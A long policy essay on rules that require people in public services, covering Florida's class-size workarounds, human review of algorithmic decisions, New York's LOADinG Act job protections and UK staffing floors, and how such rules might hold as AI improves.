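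Miami-Dade, the fourth-largest school district in the United States, put more than 7,000 pupils in such rooms in autumn 2010 and about 10,000 the following year, according to *Utilizing Online Education in Florida to Meet Mandated Class Size Limitations* (Mattox, 2012). A "facilitator" in the room kept order, tracked progress and helped with technical problems, but did not have to be a certified teacher. Certified teachers at the Florida Virtual School, a public online school, taught the courses remotely. Mattox notes that online teachers usually had many more pupils than a classroom teacher was allowed.

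The finances help explain why the district moved so quickly. Bakia, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Implementing Online Learning Labs in Schools and Districts*, found that each facilitator was responsible for about 150 pupils a day. The 39 facilitators the district funded cost $3.1 million, and officials estimated that the scheme saved more than $3.5 million in fines for oversized classes. Federal stimulus money paid for the facilitators in the first year, and the state paid for the online teaching. Even with the scheme, the district spent about $50 million that year to reach 96.5 per cent compliance with the class-size limits, and full compliance would have cost about $30 million more.

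Pupils in the 38 high schools that Bakia and colleagues studied passed 5,469 of their 7,882 half-year online courses, or 69 per cent. The study did not compare them with similar pupils in ordinary classes, so it can't show whether the computer rooms harmed their learning. Supervision was sometimes inadequate. One facilitator had nearly 90 pupils in three rooms at once, and many fell too far behind to pass. Education Week (2011) reported complaints that schools had put pupils in the rooms without giving them a choice.

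The president of the local teachers' union called the scheme "cheap education", while Fordham Institute's *An e(z)-way around class-size mandates* praised it as a creative response to rigid limits. Both could accept that the limits helped cause it. The limits applied only to ordinary classrooms, so the cheapest way to comply was to move some pupils out of them. Extending the limits to online courses would have prevented this, but the district would then have had to find more money or pay the fines. *More than two decades of Florida’s class size amendment* (Carter, 2026) reported that more than 40 schools in Hillsborough County still exceeded the limits in the past two school years.

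### A lighthouse keeper and the ticket clerks

A rule that requires a person to be present can preserve a job long after a machine takes over its main task. In 1989 Congress required the Coast Guard to keep Boston Light, the oldest lighthouse station in the United States, staffed. The Coast Guard still automated the light in 1998, but the station continued to have a keeper. Sally Snowman, a civilian who became keeper in 2003, maintained the buildings and showed visitors round until she retired at the end of 2023.

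The law protected a piece of history at little cost, and nobody had to claim that the light needed a keeper to work. The same approach would be harder to defend across a large public service. If Congress had kept keepers at hundreds of automated lighthouses, it would have paid for far more guides than visitors wanted.

A rule can protect staff without requiring a fixed number of them, as with English railway ticket offices. In July 2023 train companies proposed to close nearly all of these offices. They pointed out that passengers bought only about 12 per cent of tickets there, and said staff would move to platforms and concourses to help people. Railway rules required a public consultation first and gave two passenger watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch, the right to object.

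The consultation drew about 750,000 responses. At the end of October, the watchdogs objected to all the proposals, and the government asked the companies to drop them. The objections were largely about things the replacement arrangements could not yet do reliably. For example, ticket machines did not sell every ticket or always take cash, and a blind passenger might not find staff who could be anywhere in the station.

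This result depended on public opposition and on the government's willingness to side with it. The consultation rule set no minimum number of clerks, and a later government could approve a better plan. But the rule did require the companies to explain how passengers would get the help that clerks gave besides selling tickets. A rule requiring a clerk behind every window would have protected the jobs more securely, but it would have kept clerks at windows that hardly anyone used.

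### What do petrol attendants cost?

Bans on self-service petrol offer a rare chance to measure the effects of requiring a person to be present. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and Oregon dropped most of its ban in 2023. In most other states, drivers gradually took over the attendant's work as stations installed self-service pumps. Petrol stations are private businesses, so the comparison with public services is loose, but the bans directly protect a task that customers could otherwise do themselves with self-service pumps.

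Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) used American census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service gas stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than otherwise similar stations without self-service. The study measured the effect of self-service pumps, not of bans on them, so applying it to New Jersey is an inference. On that inference, a station there with eight attendants might need only six if drivers could serve themselves.

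Drivers paid for the additional attendants. In a 2000 study, the economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated that the bans added about 3 to 5 cents to the price of a gallon. If the station with eight attendants sold a million gallons a year, its customers would pay $30,000 to $50,000 more, or $15,000 to $25,000 for each of the two additional attendants. That is probably close to what an attendant earned at the time.

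On these figures, the bans preserved jobs at a cost fairly close to the wages of those jobs. Drivers also had their tanks filled for them, which disabled drivers in particular may value, but those who would rather have done it themselves had to pay for the service too.

### Do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

When software makes decisions, a human-presence rule often requires someone to review them. This protects a job, but it protects the public only if the reviewer notices errors. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by offering a safeguard that does not work.

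A later experiment shows how badly review can fail. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to assess, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

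Reviewers do not always defer to a computer. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that Dutch citizens and civil servants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-welfare system to show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. The staff could look at other information about the family, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit. A reviewer who sees only the computer's answer has much less information for spotting errors.

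Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions:

| | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Without review | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 50 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 99 |
| With review | 149 |

The reviewer caught 50 mistakes but made the results worse overall. To improve them, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 50 correct decisions, or about one in 200. This becomes harder as software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch but still many correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Adding a machine's help tended to improve results where people were better than the machine, but where the machine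 was better, the combination tended to do worse than the machine alone.

### How the judgement moves while the person stays

An agency can transfer a decision to software while keeping the official who signs it on the payroll. At first the official might spend 20 minutes on each case and use the software's answer as a second opinion. If the answer is usually right, managers may raise the number of cases per day. The official then has less time to read each file, and disagreeing with the software takes longer than agreeing because it requires an explanation. Eventually the official approves almost everything and loses practice at making the decision alone.

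Something close to the last stage has happened in private health insurance. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine treatment. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature on such a rejection is poor evidence of a medical judgement.

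In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score calculated by a German company counted as an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender made the final decision on the loan. An agency or company in the same position therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions merely by adding a person who follows the computer's output.

### What a person can still provide

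Supporters of human-presence rules can reply that catching errors is only one reason to have a person there. Unlike software, a named official can be questioned in court or disciplined. This accountability works only if the official has enough time and authority to change the decision. Otherwise the official may take the blame for a system that other people designed, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

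Emergencies are a stronger reason to require a person, who may be useful on the rare day when the machine fails. The second crew member on an American freight train has this role, and counting how often that person acts on an ordinary day would understate their value. A rule can provide for emergencies by requiring specific abilities, such as being able to reach a passenger within five minutes, instead of requiring someone to sit in a particular place.

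People may also want someone to appeal to. A claimant can explain to an official that a payslip is missing because an employer went bankrupt, and the official may see at once why the computer's answer is wrong. This helps only if the official has the power to stop the decision while checking it. Officials don't need to review every case beforehand, so an agency could concentrate its staff on disputed cases, as long as people who are ill or confused can also get help without filing a formal appeal.

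Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before relying on it to justify an algorithm. A benefits agency could do this by slipping known errors into reviewers' ordinary caseloads and counting how many they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. If reviewers failed, the agency could give them more time and information, or stop using the software for those decisions. Keeping the same reviewers at the same pace would protect their jobs without protecting claimants from errors.

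## What do the first laws against AI displacement in government require?

New York's first law regulating AI in state agencies, the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), aimed to protect both the public and public employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. It required trained people to review certain automated decisions and barred agencies from using automated decision-making software to displace their staff. The state repealed the review requirement before it took effect, but kept most of the job protection and has since extended it to nearly every public employer in the state.

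### Four laws in 14 months

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in June 2023 as a set of rules for government software. It contained nothing about jobs until 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed it, according to the Manhattan Institute.

The version Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), covered software that helps deliver benefits or affects people's rights or safety. An agency could use such software only under continuing review by people who understood it and had the power to change its decisions. The agency also had to assess the software at least every two years and stop using it if the assessment showed discriminatory results.

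The same act protected employees in three ways. An agency's use of automated decision-making could not:

- cause the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of employees, or cut their pay, benefits or non-overtime hours;
- transfer duties that employees currently performed to the software;
- transfer future duties that employees would ordinarily perform.

Lawmakers have rewritten the act three times since:

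| Signed | Whose jobs it protects | Software the job protection covers | Human review and impact assessments | Future duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | State employees | Software that automates, supports or replaces decisions | Required | Protected |
| February 2025 | State employees | AI systems that directly affect the public | Repealed | Not protected |
| December 2025 | Also staff of school districts and public universities | Those AI systems and other decision-making software | Partly restored | Not protected |
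| February 2026 | Also staff of counties, cities, towns and villages | Only those AI systems | Repealed | Not protected |

New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it within weeks. Those talks leave little public record, so it is hard to tell why the job protection survived and the human review did not. Gonzalez's memorandum on the February 2025 changes called some of the original requirements unnecessarily burdensome. The legislature then voted to restore impact assessments by 59 to 0 in the Senate and 143 to 2 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599*. It repealed them again eight weeks after Hochul signed them.

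The Manhattan Institute concludes that an act about accountable software has become a job-protection law. That fairly describes what remains, but the Institute is wrong that the protections simply grew broader with each of the last two laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) extended them to decision-making software that only follows fixed rules. Its *S. 8831* removed that extension but added local government employees.

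### Which software counts?

The job protection now applies only to an "artificial intelligence system", as the New York State Senate's *A. 433* defines it. The software must make predictions, recommendations or decisions, for example with machine learning, a large language model or computer vision. It must also be able to directly affect the public, meaning it controls or meaningfully influences activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The examples include decisions about policing, hiring, health care and eligibility for benefits.

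The act's definition excludes "basic calculations, basic automation" and systems that respond to set triggers in set ways. A New York agency could argue that the averaging behind Australia's Robodebt bills was only basic calculation, and that the act would therefore not stop it from replacing compliance officers with a similar system.

The act probably would not have stopped most of New York's past office automation either, because a word processor can replace a stenographer without making predictions or decisions. The state employed about 43,400 office and clerical workers in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023, according to the Empire Center, a think tank that opposes the act. More than 4,600 of the 1988 workers were senior stenographers.

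### Testing the law on a drafting assistant

Officials evidently believe the act allows the state to give its employees AI Pro, a drafting assistant that runs on Google's Gemini model. More than 1,200 employees at eight agencies tried it from autumn 2025, and 75 per cent of them said it saved them time. Hochul announced in April 2026 that the state would offer it to more than 50 agencies and other state bodies, according to NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026).

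They are almost certainly right about a summary of an internal report, which doesn't directly affect the public. A letter refusing someone a benefit is a harder case. If an official has already decided the claim and the assistant only words the letter, the assistant doesn't influence the outcome, but if it also recommends whether to refuse, it probably counts as an artificial intelligence system.

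A union would then have to show that the agency had transferred a duty, but the act does not define "duties and functions". The official could say that the duty is to decide the claim and send a correct letter, which a person still does. The union could answer that writing the letter was also a duty. The Manhattan Institute expects agencies to avoid this risk by keeping AI away from casework. The spread of AI Pro does not disprove that, because the uses the state has publicised are mostly summaries, briefs and data dashboards.

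### Testing it on an automated eligibility decision

For example, the act forbids a state agency from using a machine-learning system to decide benefit claims that its examiners now decide, even if every examiner keeps full pay, because the system would take over their existing duties. The postal layoff ban would have allowed the system in that case.

The agency would have more freedom with simpler software. If a benefit were open to every resident with an income below $30,000, a program that checked residency and income would probably fall under the exclusion for basic automation. In that case, the agency could replace the examiners with the program without breaking this act, although their union contract might still prevent this.

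The act may also fail to cover new benefits, since no employee yet decides claims for them. The original bar on transferring future duties would have covered them, but lawmakers deliberately removed it. A union would now have to argue that deciding eligibility is an existing function whatever the benefit is called, which would be difficult given that removal. Lawmakers also removed the human review, so nothing left in the act requires an official to check the new system's decisions. Claimants could therefore have less protection under a new benefit than under an old one, where experienced examiners would still handle the claims.

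### Testing it on an unfilled vacancy

Suppose one of ten examiners retires and the agency doesn't hire a replacement. If it gives the retired examiner's cases to an AI system to decide, it has probably broken the law, because the other nine still perform the same duties. If the nine use a drafting assistant to get through all the cases themselves, the agency has a much better defence, because nobody has lost a job and an examiner still makes every decision. A union could argue that the unfilled post is a "loss of position", but that phrase appears beside "discharge" and "displacement", which only happen to employees.

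The Manhattan Institute argues that the act's bar on transferring work rules out automation through attrition. The union for staff at the City University of New York (CUNY) fears that it doesn't. In *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*, Paul quotes union sources who think employers could still reduce their headcount over time as people leave. The Institute's reading fits a system that decides cases, while the union's fits a tool that makes each remaining worker faster.

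That second route could remove a lot of posts. In a British trial that the Institute cites, civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. In an office of 100 people working seven and a half hours each, that would equal the working time of almost six people. According to the Empire Center, New York's three most common office and administrative assistant jobs shrank by about 8 per cent a year between 2018 and 2023. At that rate, the office would lose six people in nine months, quite possibly without any dismissals.

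### The Nassau County bot

The best-known dispute over AI in New York's public offices arose outside the act. CSEA, the public employees' union, represents clerks and paralegals at the Nassau County District Attorney's office. In September 2025 it complained to the Public Employment Relations Board, the state body that rules on such disputes, that the office was using a bot to compile case information from the police. Union members had done that work, often on overtime, according to Long Island Press (2025). CSEA counted more than 200 people at a rally against the bot the next month.

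The union relied on a clause in its contract that says its members' work should not go to subcontractors. The clause dates from around 2021 and does not mention AI. Kris Kalender, president of the union's local branch, called AI a potentially useful tool but said the county should have negotiated over it.

The act did not cover counties at the time, but it does now, and the Manhattan Institute suggests that a union could bring the same complaint under it. This is doubtful because the act protects only non-overtime hours. The lost overtime would not count, so the union would have to rely on the bar on transferring duties. It would also have to show that the bot was an artificial intelligence system. The supplier, SVAM, sells both AI and robotic process automation, which usually means software that follows set steps to copy information between computer systems. If the bot does only that, the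 county could argue that it is basic automation and has no influence on the outcome of a prosecution.

The clerks' old contract may therefore protect them better than the new law does. The board does not appear to have published a decision.

### What has the act changed so far?

State employees have had the protection only since July 2025, so there has been little time to measure its effects. In 2026, the Manhattan Institute found no published disputes under the act. It also warned that complaints to the board usually become public only when the board decides them, often a year or more after a union files them. Some complaints may therefore still be pending. In *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), DC 37, a large union of New York City employees, asks members to report whether AI has changed their duties, which is the kind of evidence a complaint would need.

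The act also requires a public inventory of the state's AI systems. Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that the first inventory, published on 30 December 2025, listed 19 systems from 13 of roughly 100 agencies. It included Google Translate and companion robots for lonely older people, but omitted the facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010 and the chatbots that at least seven county social services departments use to handle a growing number of calls. Dru Rai, who runs the state's technology office, told lawmakers that the list was probably "smaller than it should be".

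Agencies may have a reason to leave systems out of the inventory. It uses the same definition as the job protection, so an agency that lists a system more or less admits that the protection applies to it. An agency might avoid a fight with its union by deciding that the system does not directly affect the public. Nobody has shown that any agency did this, and Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists gives a simpler explanation, that the state's guidance is ambiguous.

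Even a complete inventory would reveal little about jobs, because NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* records each system's supplier, capability and purpose, but not how many people did the work before or what they do now.

Agencies describe AI as help for their staff. The Labor Department told Zou that its job-matching software would "augment" work the department had always done. Rai (2026), in *Testimony of Dru Rai*, presented AI to the legislature's budget hearing as a way for employees to build skills, and claimed no savings in staff. Agencies would have good reason to say this under a law that forbids displacement, whatever they had planned before, so these statements are poor evidence of whether the act has changed anything.

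A fair test would compare New York's state agencies with those in similar states, measuring staffing and AI use before and after July 2025. New York's counties would not work as the comparison group, because the protection reached them less than six months later.

### Whom does the act help?

The unions appeal to the public's interests as well as their members'. Lyons (2025) wrote to the governor for the Public Employees Federation, which represents 54,000 professional, scientific and technical state employees, and pointed to significant errors in existing AI systems and the risk of bias. Lyons accepted that AI would probably raise productivity but insisted on human oversight.

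These are good arguments for the parts of the act that New York has repealed. They also give some support to the bar on transferring duties, which, unlike a ban on layoffs, can keep an official checking each case, at least where an AI system would otherwise take over. But the bar protects good and bad ways of working alike, because an agency may not transfer a task to an AI system even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the employees do.

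The Manhattan Institute and the Empire Center argue that this will make public services slower and more expensive. Some of the Institute's evidence is irrelevant. It cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers 14 per cent more productive, but those workers kept their tasks and used the assistant to do them faster, which the act may well allow. The objection is much stronger for routine claims that a system could complete alone, because automating them could save an agency the most staff time and is what the act most clearly forbids. Neither side has estimated how many jobs the act has preserved or what it has cost.

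Employees' fears are easier to document. When Paul reported on a union survey at CUNY, about 450 higher education officers, who work in administration and student services, had answered it. Forty-five per cent were concerned that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs because of AI. About 21 per cent said AI tools were already part of their duties, and 9.5 per cent said students on their campus were being steered to AI tools instead of staff like them. People worried about AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares may be lower.

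### Laws that require a human teacher

California took a narrower approach with its community colleges. An April 2024 draft, the California Legislature's *Community colleges* (2024), would have banned colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students and allowed it only as a "peripheral tool" to support faculty. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that July instead requires the instructor of record, the person formally in charge of a course, to meet the state's minimum qualifications for faculty. Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote the law, says in *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it will ensure that qualified people teach the courses.

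The change replaced a rule against displacing instructors with a requirement that colleges have a qualified person in charge of each course, which protects fewer jobs. The law does not limit how many students that person may have or how much of the teaching may be left to software. One instructor could in principle take over three colleagues' students by having an AI system do the marking and answer most of the questions. The April draft would have given those colleagues a much stronger claim against being displaced.

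Cervantes, now a state senator, has since proposed SB 928 and says it would also require human instructors at California State University. In New York, CUNY's staff won a similar rule through bargaining. Their contract allows only people employed as instructional staff to be the instructor of record for a course, online or in a classroom. It also sets up a committee of managers and union members that must meet at least twice a semester to discuss AI and other teaching technology.

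### Notice, study and contracts

Other measures would make governments consider the effect on workers without banning anything. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), a bill from April, would require public employers to give unions at least 12 months' notice before they start to buy or deploy an AI system. They would also have to analyse how many jobs the system might displace and what training staff would need, according to LegiPlex. The notice period would give unions far more time to bargain than the 90 days in the postal unions' 1978 contract, but it would also delay systems that would not displace anyone.

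California Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 21 May 2026 that directs state agencies to study how AI affects workers and how to reduce the harm, according to Duane Morris' *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026).

New York's protection lapses in July 2028, so an agency that wants to automate its casework could plan for that date. A procurement that began today might not finish much earlier. Union contracts may then matter more than the act. CSEA's members have ratified a five-year contract with the state that should outlast the act, and CSEA's *Tentative agreement invests in state workers* lists AI among the issues for which the contract updates the wording. If lawmakers let the act expire, disputes in state offices will probably resemble the one in Nassau County, with a union and an employer arguing over what their contract means by a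 bot.

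## Would these rules hold against advanced AI?

New York's law is unusual because it protects office workers, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI. Most staffing floors protect people such as nurses, teachers and train crews, who do much of their work in person. In the United Kingdom, few public-sector office workers have a staffing floor.

### How many public employees have a floor?

The UK had 6.21 million public employees in June 2026, according to the national statistics office (ONS's *Public sector employment, UK* (2026)). On a rough count, about 3 per cent of them work under a law or grant condition that sets a minimum number of staff:

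| Group | Employees | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers of infant classes in England | About 56,000 | No more than 30 pupils to one teacher |
| Nursery staff in English schools | 59,400 | Legal ratio of staff to children |
| Teachers in Scotland | About 53,000 | Grant tied to keeping up teacher numbers |
| Neighbourhood police in England and Wales | About 21,000 | Grant tied to a local target |
| Total | About 189,000 | |

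The number of infant teachers is an estimate based on the Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics*. It reports that 39,500 pupils, or 2.7 per cent of those in infant classes, were in classes of more than 30 in January 2026. That implies about 1.46 million infant pupils, or 56,000 classes at the average size of 25.9. Classes for older children have no legal size limit. The nursery figure is for 2025 and comes from the Department for Education's *Childcare and early years provider survey*. The total leaves out some smaller staffing minimums, such as infant class limits in Wales, so the true share may be slightly higher.

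The health service, which employs 2.07 million people, is the largest group without a fixed minimum. In June 2026 the health department said it had "no plans to introduce national minimum staffing level guidance" in England (UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026)). Laws in Wales and Scotland require health boards to work out how many staff they need but do not set a ratio like California's.

The share would have been about 5 per cent a year earlier, when a grant condition still set a target covering all of the roughly 148,000 police officers in England and Wales. The government dropped that target for 2026–27 and now sets one only for neighbourhood policing.

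The Civil Service employs 557,000 people, including those who decide benefit claims and run court offices. It has no general staffing minimum. The government has promised to take "appropriate measures to avoid compulsory redundancies", which helps current staff keep their jobs but lets managers leave posts empty.

### What can AI do in these offices?

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, estimated how much of the Civil Service's work AI could do. They used an AI model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts, then had eight models judge what share of each task current AI systems could perform. After weighting the adverts to match the workforce, they estimated that these systems could perform 36.3 per cent of the average role.

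Fifteen specialists in AI tools for government scored 71 of the same tasks, and their average scores closely matched the models' averages. But the specialists often disagreed with one another, and the models' scores differed sharply on some junior clerical tasks, particularly in the courts service. Some models scored these tasks near zero on the assumption that a person had to be physically involved.

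Few jobs consisted almost entirely of work AI could do. The researchers identified about 31,000 full-time posts where exposure was high and fairly even across tasks, but exposure in those posts averaged only 48 per cent. These figures may be too low, because job adverts tend to leave out routine paperwork and the models dated from 2025 and early 2026.

Governments already use AI for some of this work. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes American states using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports that two government units in Brasília processed cases 18 and 50 per cent faster after staff took a course on using free chatbots. In the second unit, a person had to review every AI-assisted draft. Gomes managed both units and taught the course.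 There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain some of the improvement.

The public's use of AI can also increase demand on these offices. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in demand for a government service. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. A surge like this gives staff more work, but it also gives the office a stronger reason to automate.

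### Why floors might hold

More capable AI would not satisfy a rule that requires a set number of people. The law would still require a teacher for an infant class of 30 even if software taught reading better. The government would have to change the law to remove the post, and the people who want to keep it are well organised.

Unions campaign for staffing minimums even where none exist. The Royal College of Nursing, a British nurses' union, argues for mandatory ratios on the grounds that low staffing is linked to complications and deaths among patients. That argument will remain strong as long as patients need someone to lift them, calm them or restart their hearts. Small children also need an adult in the room, however well software can teach them.

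The existing staffing minimums may well last, but partly because they mostly cover work that AI can't yet do. A minimum for benefits clerks would be a much harder test, because breaking it would save more money and its defenders could not point to an emergency that needs a person within minutes.

### How floors could fail

Keeping a staffing minimum costs more as AI improves. The UK Civil Service's salary bill is £21.1 billion a year, and Ledingham and colleagues estimate that £7.5 billion of that pays for work current AI could do. A minimum set at today's staffing would cost at most that £7.5 billion a year, since managers could not turn every hour saved into a job cut. When the researchers rescored some tasks with earlier versions of two of their models, the scores were about 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores rose by another 0.1, the value of the work AI could do would increase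 by about £2.1 billion a year, giving the Treasury more reason to oppose a minimum.

Some staffing minimums have exceptions that better AI could help employers qualify for. American railways can seek approval for a one-person crew if it would be as safe as a two-person crew, and some Japanese care homes can qualify for a lower staffing ratio by using monitors. AI that could handle more of a conductor's duties would make one-person crews easier to justify without any change in the law. California's nurse ratio has no such exception, which makes it more durable but prevents hospitals from getting a lower ratio by showing that it would be safe.

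Work can also move to places the rule does not cover, as when Florida's schools put pupils in online courses to comply with class-size limits. With AI, the work may move to a chatbot on someone's phone. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 per cent of requests to Google's Gemini are already about dealing with government. A staffing floor at an advice office would not stop people from asking a chatbot instead, and a council might eventually close an office that few people visited.

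An office could also keep all its staff and let software make the decisions. Ledingham and colleagues asked an AI model to redesign 10,000 civil service roles, and it replaced about 12 per cent of the tasks. Two-thirds of the new tasks explicitly involved checking AI output. In the redesigned roles, checking and assurance took up 14.5 per cent of the working week, up from 8.7 per cent. These changes were hypothetical, but an office that made them would comply with any headcount rule. How much real control its staff kept would depend on how well they caught the software's errors, which human reviewers often miss.

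Governments can also drop a floor. UK ministers abolished the police headcount target in an annual funding statement, saying it had sometimes led forces to put more officers in back offices (UK Parliament's *Final Police Funding Settlement (England and Wales) 2026-27* (2026)). More than 12,000 officers still worked in support roles, including over 200 in human resources, according to Police Professional's *Home Office hails officer redeployment after neighbourhood policing boost*. As in San Francisco, a rule meant to put police on the streets had kept some at desks. The funding statement also announced money for a national centre for AI in policing.

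Forces appear to have met the new neighbourhood target partly by moving people from other roles. Neighbourhood teams grew by 3,814 full-time posts in the year to March 2026, while the total police workforce fell by 1,332 (Home Office, *Police workforce, England and Wales*, 2026). Those figures date from just before the old target ended, so they can't show whether forces have cut officers since then.

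Scotland kept its rule but did not enforce it. Ministers set aside £145.5 million for councils to maintain teacher numbers in 2024–25. Some councils did not maintain them, but still received the money in full, according to the Scottish Government's *Materials and communications related to funding made available to local authorities*.

### How fast could a workforce shrink without layoffs?

A government that promises not to dismiss anyone can still cut its workforce quickly if it stops hiring. If a share a of the staff leaves each year and nobody replaces them, the share remaining after n years is

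(1 − a)ⁿ

At 7 per cent a year, the workforce halves in about 9.6 years. At 10 per cent, it takes about 6.6 years. For an office that starts with 100 people:

| Yearly departures | Share replaced | Staff after 5 years | Staff after 10 years | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | None | 70 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 7% | Half | 84 | 70 | 19.5 |
| 10% | None | 59 | 35 | 6.6 |

The 7 per cent case is close to the UK Civil Service, where turnover was 6.9 per cent in 2025–26 (Markson, *Civil Service Statistics*). About 38,000 people left, mostly by resigning or retiring, and about 43,000 joined. With a floor of 80 people, the first office in the table would stop shrinking after about three years and would then have to replace everyone who left.

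Ledingham and colleagues expect AI to change the Civil Service mainly through unfilled posts and changes to the work itself. Hiring may already have begun to adjust. They compared openings for 949 types of job before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the second year after the release, a typical type of job that was one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10 per cent fewer openings than it otherwise would have. They did not observe which offices used AI, so they can't show that AI caused the fall.

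Much of the harm would fall on people starting their careers. In another exercise, the researchers had an AI model remove one post from each of 80 teams and reorganise the work. It never cut a senior post. Junior posts fell by 13.6 per cent, while senior posts rose slightly because the model upgraded a few jobs. If managers made similar choices, a promise of no layoffs would protect current officials but leave fewer openings for the people who might replace them.

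The Dutch government has a much more explicit plan. It intends to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). Police and defence are exempt. If Dutch turnover is also about 7 per cent a year, the government could cut that many jobs by 2035 and still replace roughly three-quarters of the people who leave. A hiring freeze would take a little over two years. The planned saving is €140,000 per job, so it presumably includes more than wages.

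Attrition could still be much slower than AI progress. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued, the length would grow about 35-fold in three years, while a workforce losing 7 per cent a year would shrink by only a fifth. Processing benefit claims is not a software task, but if AI improved at it anywhere near as fast, governments would have far more staff than they needed and would be tempted to break their promises about layoffs.

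Attrition would be fast enough if slower forecasts of AI progress are right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A workforce that lost 7 per cent of its staff each year from 2026, without replacing them, would have only about a fifth left by then. However, the forecast predates much of the recent progress in AI.

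These calculations assume that people keep leaving at the same rate. Resignations account for almost half of departures from the UK Civil Service, and officials may stop resigning if AI makes other office jobs scarce. If people left only by retiring, at today's rate, turnover would be about 2 per cent a year and the workforce would take about 35 years to halve. A no-layoff promise would therefore cost the government most when other jobs were scarce, which is also when employees would most need it.

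### Other reasons why governments adopt AI slowly

Staffing floors are probably a minor obstacle to AI in government offices because few offices have them. Ledingham and colleagues point to restricted access to data, old computer systems, procurement, a lack of skills and the need to account for public decisions. They add that strong unions and the commitment to avoid redundancies limit how quickly departments can cut jobs, but neither is a rule that fixes the number of staff.

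*Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) identifies 13 data-related problems, based on 43 studies and the views of 21 experts. For example, records are often incomplete or sit in separate systems that can't exchange them. An AI system can't check a claimant's earnings if the benefits office has no lawful way to get the tax office's records. However, the review set out to find data problems and did not measure how long each one delays a project. It covered studies only up to 2024, when AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were less capable than they are now.

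Gomes argues that training was the main barrier in the Brazilian units. The course took 20 hours and the software was free. If that holds elsewhere, governments could remove the barrier in months, whereas replacing an old benefits system might take years.

Better AI may remove some of these obstacles. It can help clean up records, and people need less training to use software that understands ordinary language. It cannot remove a staffing floor, so if governments extended floors to office work, the floors might become a more important cause of delay as the other causes fade.

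Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the other causes will fade quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability spreads only as fast as organisations can change around it, which usually takes decades. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI. The civil service roles that the AI model redesigned also shifted towards supervising AI.

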